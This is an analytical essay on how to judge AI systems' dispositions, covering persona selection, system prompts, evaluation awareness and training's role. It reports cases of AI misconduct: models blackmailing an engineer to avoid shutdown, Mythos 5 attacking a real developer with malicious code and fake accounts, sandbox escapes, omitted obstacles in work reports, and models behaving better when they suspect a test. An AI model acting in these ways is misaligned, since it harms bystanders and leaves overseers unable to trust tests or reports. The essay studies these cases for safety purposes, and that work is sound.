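The published counts also include a real case that resembles models A and B. Claude Opus 4.1 had a higher rate of unsanctioned behaviour than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in ten of the eleven settings, although in one of the ten both rates were below 1%. When compiling a review of security alerts, Opus 4.1 failed to flag a wrong automated decision in 36% of runs, compared with 3% for Sonnet 4.5. Some of these failures may reflect confusion about the task, which would be a matter of capability. In the eleventh setting, a user asked for an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips, and Sonnet 4.5 failed to send it in 53% of runs, compared with 7% for Opus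 4.1. The generalisation that Opus 4.1 misbehaves more, though fair for the other ten settings, is badly wrong for this one.

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that strategic factors explain a significant part of unsanctioned behaviour. UK AISI adds that the results support interpreting earlier one-off examples as partly a sign of genuine misalignment in those situations. Neither concludes that the models have goals of their own and pursue them against people. A conflict of goals might affect a model's behaviour because the model is pursuing a goal, or only because the conflict draws attention to the opportunity for unsanctioned behaviour. In the chip-purchase setting, the newest Claude models almost never withheld the email without a conflict of goals, and when they did withhold it, they often asked the user for clarification first, which may have been reasonable.

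Whether the action would work had little effect on how often the models took it, which is some evidence that they were not calculating consequences. However, the experimenters signalled this factor more subtly than the conflicts and threats. They also adjusted the settings until unsanctioned behaviour appeared, and some models showed signs of recognising a test, so the rates may not carry over to ordinary use.

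A tester can establish that goal conflict raises the rate of a behaviour without knowing why, just as an engineer can measure fragility without studying molecules. The reason matters for predicting behaviour in new situations. If the models are pursuing goals, a conflict that the text barely mentions should still raise the rate. If the conflict works by drawing attention to the opportunity, drawing attention to it in another way should raise the rate even without a conflict.

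### When a pattern counts as a disposition

The conditional-profile view risks counting every pattern as a disposition, because any set of results can be written as a list of conditions and behaviours. If an assistant happened to overpraise the third essay on Tuesday and not the fourth, someone could write "if it is the third essay on Tuesday, then praise". No result could count against a view that accepted such lists. An internal-basis view on which every reply is intrinsic has the same problem.

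One remedy is to require that the pattern repeat. The camp researchers did this by comparing two separate sets of episodes. AI systems meet this requirement more easily, so meeting it proves less. As long as nobody changes the weights or settings, the same prompt produces the same probabilities every time, so even an accidental reaction to one odd phrase will repeat. The tester therefore has to use new essays from new users.

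A pattern should also predict behaviour in contexts that the tester did not use to find it. The flattering assistant's record in chat and code review fits several patterns. It may overpraise people who are invested in their work, or it may overpraise prose and not code. These two explanations predict different responses to a hobbyist who proudly pastes the code of a first computer game into chat, and to an office worker who wants a dull press release checked and doesn't care how it turns out. If the assistant overpraises the game and is blunt about the press release, investment is the better explanation.

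The tester has to write these predictions down beforehand. Järviniemi and colleagues describe how easily the order gets reversed. Suppose researchers keep adjusting a scenario that contains a threat to the AI until the model misbehaves. If they then remove the threat, the model will probably misbehave less even if the threat never mattered, because they had selected a version in which the rate of misbehaviour happened to be high. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues adjusted their settings using random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. They had also registered their main research questions in advance.

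It is hard to say in general how accurate a profile's predictions must be, but we can compare them with simpler ones. One simpler prediction is the model's overall average, which is 50% for model A. If A overpraises close to 80% of the time in a new context with invested users, the profile contains information that a trait score lacks. Another is that the model will do what other models do in the same context. A profile that predicts no better than this may still be a real disposition, but one that the models share. Trhlik and colleagues may have found a shared profile of this kind, since all five of their models shifted in the same pattern between contexts. Predicting the models' responses to a further writing task in advance would help to show whether they had.

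A situationist might reply that this amounts to a collection of Doris's local traits, such as flattering people in chat and being blunt in code review. Both accounts fit the contexts already tested, but only a profile based on investment gives a reason to expect particular behaviour in a new context, such as a tutoring product. If its predictions keep failing, the situationist has the better description.

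The school can run this test before it buys the tutor by having people rate how invested a few dozen pupils sound in their messages, writing down the predicted rate of overpraise, and then submitting the essays. If the prediction fails, the school knows only how the assistant behaves in two products that the school does not intend to use.

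## Which thing has the disposition: the model, the character or the product

The school would learn something about "the assistant" by testing its prediction, but that phrase can refer to three things. It can mean the weights, which the chat product and the code review tool share; the helpful character that those weights enact and that users take themselves to be talking to; or the product, which includes the system prompt, the tools and any filters. An intrinsic property has to be intrinsic to something, and a behaviour can be intrinsic to the product without being intrinsic to the weights.

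Suppose the chat product's system prompt contains the line "Encourage new writers". A copy of the whole product would flatter hopeful writers, so by the duplicate test the product is intrinsically disposed to flatter them. A copy of the weights running without that line might be blunt. The weights would then have only a disposition to flatter when told to encourage writers. The character might be a sincere flatterer, or a frank critic following the instruction, who would probably give an honest opinion if a user begged for one.

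The choice of bearer also changes what some earlier results mean. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, persona prompts accounted for 79% of the variance in kindness scores. If the weights are the bearer, those prompts are situations, and kindness depends heavily on the situation. If the character is the bearer, the corporate and empathetic prompts produced different characters, and a difference in kindness between them is no more surprising than one between two people. The experiment would then not test whether any one character is stable.

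### How training selects a character

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues set out the persona selection model, their account of the character. They do not claim to have originated the underlying idea, which several writers had discussed since 2022.

On this account, a network that learns during pre-training to continue speeches, stories and forum arguments can simulate a wide range of characters, including real people, fictional people and the AIs of science fiction.

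Post-training then selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it. Suppose a training example rewards the reply y to the input x. On this account, the example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x. Marks and colleagues compare the process to Bayesian updating, in which evidence raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it. In symbols:

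P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character) × P(y | x, character)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives a 20% probability to the Assistant being a flatterer and 80% to it being an honest critic. A training example then rewards gushing praise for a dull poem, which the flatterer would write 80% of the time and the critic 10%. Multiplying gives 0.16 for the flatterer and 0.08 for the critic, so the probability of the flatterer rises to about 67%. Flatterers also praise bad business plans, so the training would affect much more than the model's responses to poetry. The same reasoning could explain why training a model to write insecure code can make it express hostility to people in general.

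Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat overstated to say that post-training only revises such probabilities. The example also makes characters simpler than they need to be. Pre-training text surely contains teachers who are gentle about poems and strict about sums, so the selected character's own dispositions could vary with the subject.

In a 2023 experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but gave it no examples of German replies. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it replied in German. The character and the weights therefore have different dispositions, since answering in German is a general trait of Pangolin, while the weights are disposed to produce German only when Pangolin is speaking.

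### Evidence for the persona selection model

Some of the evidence comes from Claude models speaking as if they were human. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It is hard to see why post-training would reward such remarks, but they make sense if the model draws on human characters when it writes the Assistant's lines.

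In another case, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, including words about not revealing a secret goal. The model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock goal of runaway AIs in stories. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged that goal. The case is good evidence that the model draws on such stories, but it does little to show that Claude has a secret goal, because the researchers' opening words had already supplied one.

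Studies of the network's internal activity offer more direct support. Templeton and colleagues (2024) identified patterns strongly active when a model processes text about sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic people. Injecting those patterns into the model made the Assistant behave in those ways. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in that activity, the "Assistant Axis", that tracks how strongly a model is acting as an assistant. The Assistant lies at one end, close to helpful, professional human types. The same axis exists in the corresponding base models, which suggests that post-training selected a region that was already there.

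This evidence may make the persona selection model look better than it is. As Marks and colleagues acknowledge, researchers may find it easier to interpret patterns left over from pre-training than patterns that post-training creates. In one study, patterns that appeared only after post-training made up less than 1% of the total, but such patterns often concern refusal, one of the behaviours people most readily call built in.

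Some behaviour also doesn't resemble that of any plausible character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that it does, answered that it doesn't, then apologised and changed its answer. Marks and colleagues guess that the model was trying to combine two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, one who says "no" to simple arithmetic questions and one who is knowledgeable. They may be right, but if every inhuman mistake can count as a poor imitation of a human, it is hard to find evidence against the theory. A simple bias towards "no", of the kind researchers have found in other models, would explain the first wrong answer without involving a character.

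### Whether the model has aims behind the character

Even if post-training selects a character, that character may not account for everything the system does. People who suspect it doesn't sometimes picture the model as a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the model has its own, possibly alien, aims and plays the Assistant only to serve them. On the opposite view, the model is like an operating system running a simulation, and only the simulated characters, including the Assistant, have aims.

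If the model only simulates the Assistant, anyone who fully understood the Assistant could predict the system's behaviour, apart from errors in the simulation. If the model has its own aims, the Assistant could be consistently honest in ordinary use, and that honesty could still be a poor guide to how the system would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

Researchers can look for aims behind the character by removing the dialogue in which it appears. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it didn't write a poem but continued the text as though the request were part of a computer file, much as a base model might. They take such cases as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth reading, because the model shows no sign of pursuing goals once the Assistant is absent. However, a model that concealed its goals well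 would behave the same way.

A coin-flip experiment gave a less clear-cut result. The researchers wrote a user's message saying that a coin would decide the next task. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, which is among the tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 most prefers, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, so the model had to finish the user's sentence rather than write the Assistant's reply. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The effect held across 50 variants, which used different tasks and swapped the sides of the coin. The base model typically gave each side about 50%.

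Text prediction alone would not lead a model to predict that coins will land the way the Assistant would like, so post-training must have changed more than the Assistant's own lines. The model may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, as the shoggoth reading holds. Alternatively, the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other voices the model simulates, or the model may have learned to predict stories in which events suit the Assistant. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, but in each case a preference that began with one character now affects text in which that character is not speaking.

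Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility, in which the model has a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might play an honest Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up.

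Bob doesn't know who won, and Alice never gets the question, so neither character is dishonest. Yet the weights contain the answer, and the user receives a denial. The disposition to mislead is intrinsic to the weights, because they contain the mechanism that switches characters. It belongs to neither character, so even long interviews with Alice and Bob to test their honesty would not reveal it.

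### Giving the character another name

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, varied the character while keeping the weights fixed. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research. The AI was named Claude in one version and had randomly chosen names in the others. The model misbehaved significantly more often under the other names, although it still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude.

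Their explanation is that nearly all of the Claude 4 models' training in good conduct consisted of ordinary chat, without the tools that an agent uses. They suggest that where this training gives too little guidance, the model falls back on what it learned in pre-training, treating the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continuing with what an AI in such a story would do. The name "Claude" partly prevents this because it leads the model to return to the character that received the training in good conduct.

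The result can be read as showing a single conditional disposition in the weights, to misbehave more when the AI has an unfamiliar name, or as suggesting that Claude is better behaved than the other AI characters the same model can play. But changing only the name may not have changed the whole character. "Claude" could be a word that often accompanied good behaviour in training and now triggers it, much as signs of an evaluation trigger type hints. An experimenter could test this by keeping an unfamiliar name but giving the AI Claude's tone, interests and sense of humour. If the character matters, misbehaviour should fall even though the prompt mentions neither Claude nor ethics.

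The rate was also high when the AI was named Claude. Those runs can't be excused by saying that the model was playing another AI and was not really Claude, as someone might say of the worst cases, unless there is some further reason to think the model had dropped the Claude character.

Businesses make a similar change when they build a customer service bot on Claude and give it a new name. The experiment gives them a reason to test the bot under the name customers will see. It does not show that such bots behave worse, because it used a contrived scenario and a model that Anthropic replaced long ago.

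The model and the character can differ even when the model has not been given a new name. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. The trained models answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think". This difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the model does not fully identify with the Claude character. A questionnaire that addresses the model as "you" may therefore measure something other than Claude.

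### Whether the product or the model is at fault

Companies also distinguish the model from the product when they explain failures. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to OpenAI's summary, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. For example, an agent might not mention that it never found a file it needed. OpenAI offers the models in ChatGPT Work, in Codex and through an interface for other developers (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), so each model's weights serve several products.

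Suppose OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to list every obstacle, much as it once added one against goblins, and the omissions became rarer. Codex would then be more forthcoming than the model inside it. The weights would still be disposed to omit obstacles without such an instruction, so a company that built its own coding tool on GPT-6.2 would have to deal with the problem separately. But the weights would also be disposed to report more fully when instructed, or the instruction would not have worked. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) titles one section "Blocker Deception", which suggests an intention to mislead. The instruction's success would not settle whether the model had that intention, since the instruction could work as well on a careless model as on a deceptive one.

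xAI blamed outdated instructions for Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025. Its statement, which a Dutch web page called *Groks instructies* reproduces, described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". The code update that brought the instructions back was active for 16 hours.

Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* quotes some of the instructions, which described the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and urged it to "keep it engaging". The bot could also read users' posts about it as they appeared. At first it was inconsistent, praising Hitler when users baited it and condemning him when they followed up. It then chose the name "MechaHitler" in reply to one user. That post attracted attention, and the bot began using the name in other conversations, which attracted more attention.

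The best evidence for xAI's diagnosis is that the Grok chatbot on the company's own website did not change in this way. If both products ran the same weights, something else about the bot on X must have caused the change. The comparison cannot show what, because the website version differed in at least two ways. It lacked the live reaction from users and, presumably, the old instructions.

It also doesn't rule out a contribution from the model. None of the quoted instructions mentions Hitler, and a bot could offend the politically correct by being a rude but conventional conservative. Understanding AI suggests that Grok adopted a cartoonishly evil character instead. One explanation, from the persona selection model, is that the instructions and the extremist posts together made such a character the most likely speaker. How likely that character was would depend on the language model's weights.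 xAI could have tested its claim of being "independent of the underlying language model" by giving the same instructions and posts to several other companies' models. If those models had stayed civil, the claim would be wrong, even though the update set off the episode.

The product on X was therefore disposed to post antisemitic remarks for those 16 hours, and lost that disposition when xAI removed the code. The weights were disposed to produce such remarks under such conditions both before and after those hours. Antisemitism was a trait of MechaHitler, but apparently not of the character that people met on the website. By contrast, The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI promised "a fix to the underlying model" for Grok 4's habit of looking up Elon Musk's opinions.

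### Whether a system prompt is part of the design

The system prompt is arguably part of the design because a company chooses it, tests it and ships it, and most users never use the model without it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) lists safety measures that the company designed at the level of the model, such as specialised training, and at the level of the product.

Prompts have also produced behaviour that people now associate with training. In 2021 Askell and colleagues got a language model to act as an assistant by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's message. If prompts are not part of the design, it is hard to say who designed that assistant's helpfulness. ChatGPT's first system prompt described a generic "Assistant". In January 2023, according to Understanding AI, OpenAI changed its opening to "You are ChatGPT", which made ChatGPT the character.

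A prompt and training can have similar effects inside the network. Chen and colleagues (2025), whose work Marks and colleagues summarise, found internal patterns that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Training data, a system prompt or a few examples in the conversation can each strengthen or weaken these patterns. An investigator who saw only a strong sycophancy pattern might not be able to tell whether it came from the prompt or from training.

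The case against counting the prompt as part of the system is that anyone who controls the prompt can replace it without touching the model, so another customer can run the same weights with the opposite instructions. The prompt also does nothing without a model, and its effect can vary between models. The line "Encourage new writers" might make one model kind and another fawning. If the prompt does count, it is unclear what else should. For example, xAI decided to let its bot read users' posts, which made the connection to the feed part of the design but not the posts themselves.

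One set of weights serves many products at once, while a system prompt usually serves only one. This difference matters more than ease of replacement when deciding whether to exclude prompts from a system's design, because anyone predicting a new product from an old one has to know what the two will share. Ease of replacement cannot be the whole reason for excluding prompts, since a car's tyres are easy to replace and are still part of its design. Weights can also be replaced quickly, as when OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day.

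Both cases are sound because they concern different bearers of the disposition. A prompt that the company wrote is part of the product's design but external to the model. xAI could therefore be right that an instruction triggered Grok's posts and still be responsible for them, since it built the product that contained the instruction. The same distinction applies to claims about safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the company's production safeguards at the time would have prevented an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download. This supports confidence in products with those safeguards, but it doesn't show what the model would do without them.

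The school is buying a product, so it should test the tutor with the system prompt and name it will have when pupils use it. It should also ask the supplier to tell it about any change to the prompt. After such a change, the school's results would describe a tutor no longer in use, even if every weight were the same. The same would be true if the supplier kept the name and prompt but installed a new model.

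## Whether behaviour in tests shows what a system does in use

Even if the school tests the exact tutor it is buying, with the right prompt and name, it may get misleading results if the tutor behaves differently when tested. Suppose the school submits forty weak essays in one afternoon, all on the same topic and from one account. Pupils don't use a tutor like that. A model that detected the pattern might be franker than it would be with a child at home, and the school would wrongly conclude that the tutor doesn't flatter pupils.

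Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it may be in a test, whether or not it mentions this. The school could record the tutor's conditional profile by varying the subject, the pupil's age and how invested the pupil sounds. But if all these contexts look like tests, they share a feature that real use lacks, and the school has never varied it.

A little algebra shows how large the error can be. Let s be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, a its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects one, and b its rate when it doesn't. The rate that the tester observes is then

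r = s·a + (1 − s)·b

If the model rarely suspects a test in real use, users see the behaviour at a rate close to b. For example, if the model suspects a test in 90% of trials (s), never shows the behaviour when it does (a = 0%), and shows it 40% of the time when it doesn't (b), the tester observes a rate of 4% while users see close to 40%. More tests of the same kind would only make the estimate of 4% more precise.

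### The attack on a real developer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing how well AI models could break into a simulated computer network. It ran one challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The models took 19 such actions in total, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber operations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose developer had nothing to do with the test, then created fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. The developer never accepted it, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

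Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", so it may have taken them for characters in the exercise. If so, it was disposed to attack simulated targets, as the task required, and was mistaken about who was real. In August the institute's researchers were still unsure how far the model had believed the people were simulated, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

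Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested the explanation by replaying the run. On long tasks, a model periodically continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the developer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet connection was real. They then let the model continue while another program simulated the results of its actions, so that nothing reached the internet. They also asked it separately whether the attack would harm a real person.

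With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would do harm and fell outside the task. But the additions did not lower the attack rate, and with all 16 in place the model continued the attack in every run. It stopped in most runs only when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, and it still continued in 3 of 25.

These results count heavily against the innocent explanation. If a mistake about the developer had caused the attack, correcting the mistake should have reduced it. A prohibition changed the model's behaviour, but telling it that its victim was real did not. The replays were themselves simulations, so the model could have disbelieved the additions and been right. Its answers to the direct questions make such disbelief less likely, though they came from separate runs and may not reflect what it was assuming while it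 worked.

Mythos 5's arguments for thinking the developer was simulated were also poor. It often cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers commonly use such files. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured any reasoning that let a model finish its tasks, although they lacked the training records to check.

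*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which Anthropic published the same day, reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered this about as serious as an earlier case in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software during a different exercise.

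Anthropic first attributed that earlier case to the model's belief that it was in a simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September, partly because separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the rest of the task, were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system. Anthropic also conceded that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misconduct this severe. It still thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. That may well be right, but Anthropic is again predicting behaviour in untested contexts from behaviour in tested ones.

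### Why newer models did better

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and ran eight models on them to measure how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The table shows each model's rate and the main kind of reason that appeared in its private reasoning when it refrained.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
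|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros need different interpretations. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked too difficult, so it might well attack if attacking were easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it reached the limit on how much text it could process before the run was due to end.

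Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did clearly better than it, and Mythos 5.2 improved further. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to confine a model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

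The newer models may simply have better dispositions. Anthropic suggests that improved training contributed, and some evidence supports this. When Anthropic added more training environments aimed at good conduct, a model showed less biased reasoning on a test it had not trained on.

But the newer models may instead be better at recognising tests. In the 100 challenges, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, an alignment test being a test of whether a model behaves as people intend. The later Anthropic models did so much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that, in a UK government test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

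Suppose Mythos 5.2 was equally suspicious in Anthropic's sandbox and never misbehaved when it was suspicious. All its misconduct would then have come from the other 4% of scenarios, so an overall rate of 3.1% would mean a rate of about 78% in those scenarios, twice the overall rate for Mythos 5. This is an extreme case that combines figures from two different tests, and a model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily concluded that it is. The low score is also compatible with suspicion making no difference to Mythos 5.2, in which case its rate in similar situations outside a test would also be about 3.1%.

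Suspicion can also distort results in the opposite direction, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack more freely, believing that nobody can get hurt. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it still tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. In Anthropic's replication of the earlier incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Mythos 5 took harmful actions roughly 80% of the time. Testers therefore need to distinguish a model's belief that its environment is fake, which may inflate the rate of misconduct, from a belief that its behaviour is being checked, which may hide misconduct.

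An attack in a test can still be evidence of how a model would behave in use, even if the model suspected a simulation, because models sometimes suspect the same thing in real use. Mythos 5 had the same suspicion about a real developer. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI also found models suspecting a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, and they advise testers to treat misconduct in a supposed simulation as important evidence of misalignment.

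### Separating better dispositions from better recognition of tests

The most direct approach is to make test scenarios more realistic. The school could collect essays that pupils wrote in earlier years, keep their spelling mistakes, and submit them from different accounts over several weeks. If the tutor gave no sign of detecting a test and still criticised the essays frankly, the school would have much better evidence than it got from submitting forty essays in an afternoon.

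Tests are hardest to make realistic in the situations where realism matters most. In Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, the model considered the possibility that it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that this rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown or discovering unethical information. Such situations are rare in ordinary work, so their subject alone may be enough for a model to recognise a test.

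Testers can also look separately at the runs in which a model voiced no suspicion of being tested, but a model that often voices suspicion leaves few of these. If it does so in 96% of 300 runs, only 12 remain. A model that misbehaves in 22% of the runs where it voices no suspicion would still have about one chance in twenty of behaving well in all 12. These runs may also differ from the others in some further way, such as having simpler tasks.

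A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Mythos 5 raised the idea that the 100 challenges were a test of alignment unprompted in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it about their purpose, it identified a test of alignment in 45% of its answers. The question may have suggested the idea, so 45% is probably too high an estimate of how often the model suspected a test while working, but 2% may be too low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

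A replay restarts a run from the same point with one fact changed, which can show whether that fact affects what the model does. The replays of the July attack tested whether it mattered that the victim was real. To study evaluation awareness, the changed fact has to concern observation. Anthropic made one such change when it questioned Mythos 5 about the earlier incident. The model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that outside observers would not see its answers. This is evidence that observation affects what Mythos 5 says, but not that observation affects whether the model attacks.

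If changing the fact makes no difference, the result is harder to interpret, because the experimenter controls what the model reads but not what it infers. A model that very readily infers it is being tested might treat "this is not a test" as evidence of a test, since few real users would write that.

Researchers can try to get around this by comparing the network's internal activity on text that describes tests with its activity on ordinary requests, and looking for a pattern that separates the two. Checking for that pattern during a run could reveal a suspicion of being tested that doesn't appear in the model's output. For the earlier incident, Anthropic found weak signs that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. But a pattern that accompanies tests might represent something broader, such as fiction or school exercises, and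 detecting it cannot show that it affects behaviour.

An experimenter can test whether a model's good behaviour depends on recognising tests by weakening the internal pattern linked to that recognition, leaving the prompt alone, and checking whether the model behaves worse. The experimenter can check this method on the model that Hua and colleagues trained to write type hints during evaluations, because its habit is already known. If weakening the pattern stops the type hints while the signs of an evaluation are still in the prompt, the experimenter has probably found the right pattern. With a model like Mythos 5.2, a sharp rise in misconduct would suggest that its good scores depended on recognising tests. The experimenter would also need to disturb some unrelated patterns by the same amount, since a model might misbehave simply because the intervention had damaged its reasoning. If misconduct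 did not rise, the case for better dispositions would be stronger, but the model might have a second way of recognising tests that the experimenter had missed.

### Good conduct under suspected observation

If these methods all show that a model behaves well when it suspects a test and badly otherwise, its good conduct is part of a stable conditional profile. On both the internal-basis view and the conditional-profile view, that conduct could be built in as firmly as the type hints are. The suspicion can be one of the disposition's conditions, and need not be treated as hiding the model's real disposition.

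The testers, however, wanted to know how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. They accurately measured a real disposition, but not that one. On the trait view, good conduct this narrow would not count as a trait.

What the tutor responds to also matters in practice. The school could have teachers read a sample of the tutor's replies, and say so in the system prompt. This would make the tutor frank in ordinary use if it responds to signs of oversight in general, but would have no effect if it responds only to signs of an artificial test, such as forty essays on one topic from a single account.

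## What would show that training produced a disposition

Suppose the school tests the tutor realistically and finds that it flatters pupils. The supplier replies that nobody trained it to. This could mean that the tutor would have flattered pupils even without the supplier's training, that the training never rewarded flattery, or that the supplier never wanted flattery. Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true, and each needs different evidence.

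Showing that training produced a disposition, such as flattering users, requires finding out what the model would have done without that training. The best evidence is a second model whose training differs only in the part thought to be responsible. If the second model doesn't flatter users, that part made the difference. Almost any habit of an assistant counts as a product of post-training when the comparison is with a base model, which hasn't been trained to act as an assistant. Comparing two assistants, one trained with users' thumbs-up ratings and one without, would be much more informative.

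An investigator needs the training records to show that training rewarded flattery or offered examples of it to imitate. But the investigator can't tell from the records alone whether the reward had any effect, since the model may have flattered just as much beforehand. OpenAI had such records for the goblins, but it had no comparison run without the reward.

The evidence of what a developer intended is in its specifications, instructions to raters and messages between staff. The model's behaviour is a poor guide to that intention. GPT-4o, for example, became more sycophantic even though OpenAI's published policy discouraged sycophancy.

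### Three explanations for blackmail

Anthropic had to work out where a disposition came from when its Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in a fictional test. In the test, a model handling a company's email learns that an engineer who is having an affair is about to shut it down. Models that threatened to expose the affair often acknowledged in their reasoning that this could be blackmail, then argued that a shutdown would stop them from pursuing their assigned goal.

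Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the bad conduct. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless might have accidentally rewarded it. The conduct might have spread from other parts of post-training, such as those that teach skills. Or the chat-based training in good conduct might have left a gap that habits from pre-training filled, which is how they explain the worse conduct under names other than Claude. Only the first two explanations attribute the conduct to something post-training did.

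The researchers favour the gap as the explanation, partly because of what happened during reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model and tracked their behaviour during this training. Behaviour improved, even in the version with no special preparation, whereas it should have got worse if the rewards had been reinforcing blackmail. This is decent evidence against accidental reward, but weaker evidence against a spread from other training, because the run used only environments aimed at harmlessness and left out those that teach skills.

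In a more direct test of the gap, the researchers altered chat exercises in which a user makes a harmful request, adding more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools the model could call. The user's message stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for the request. Models trained with some of these exercises improved slightly but significantly faster on the tests of agents. One would expect even a superficial resemblance to an agent's work to help if the problem was that training in good conduct had never looked like such work.

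The researchers also tried to change the habits the model was supposedly falling back on. They trained a base model on invented stories about AIs that behave well, none of them written to be about blackmail, and then on generic chat. It misbehaved less than a model trained without the stories. Training on a larger collection of stories and documents about Claude's constitution reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

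However, a remedy can work without reversing the cause. A model that had learned blackmail from badly chosen rewards might also improve after training on stories about admirable AIs. Kutasov and colleagues added good stories without removing the bad ones. To show that science fiction was the source, they would have had to pre-train a model without it, which would be very expensive. The gap is still the best of the three explanations because several different experiments fit it, but the claim about fiction is closer to a reasonable guess.

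The same behaviour can have a different origin in another company's models. Developers often train a model on replies written by an existing "teacher" model. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) traced blackmail by Google's Gemini in this scenario largely to its teacher. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the replies eliminated the blackmail, but dropping the prompts from the training data did not.

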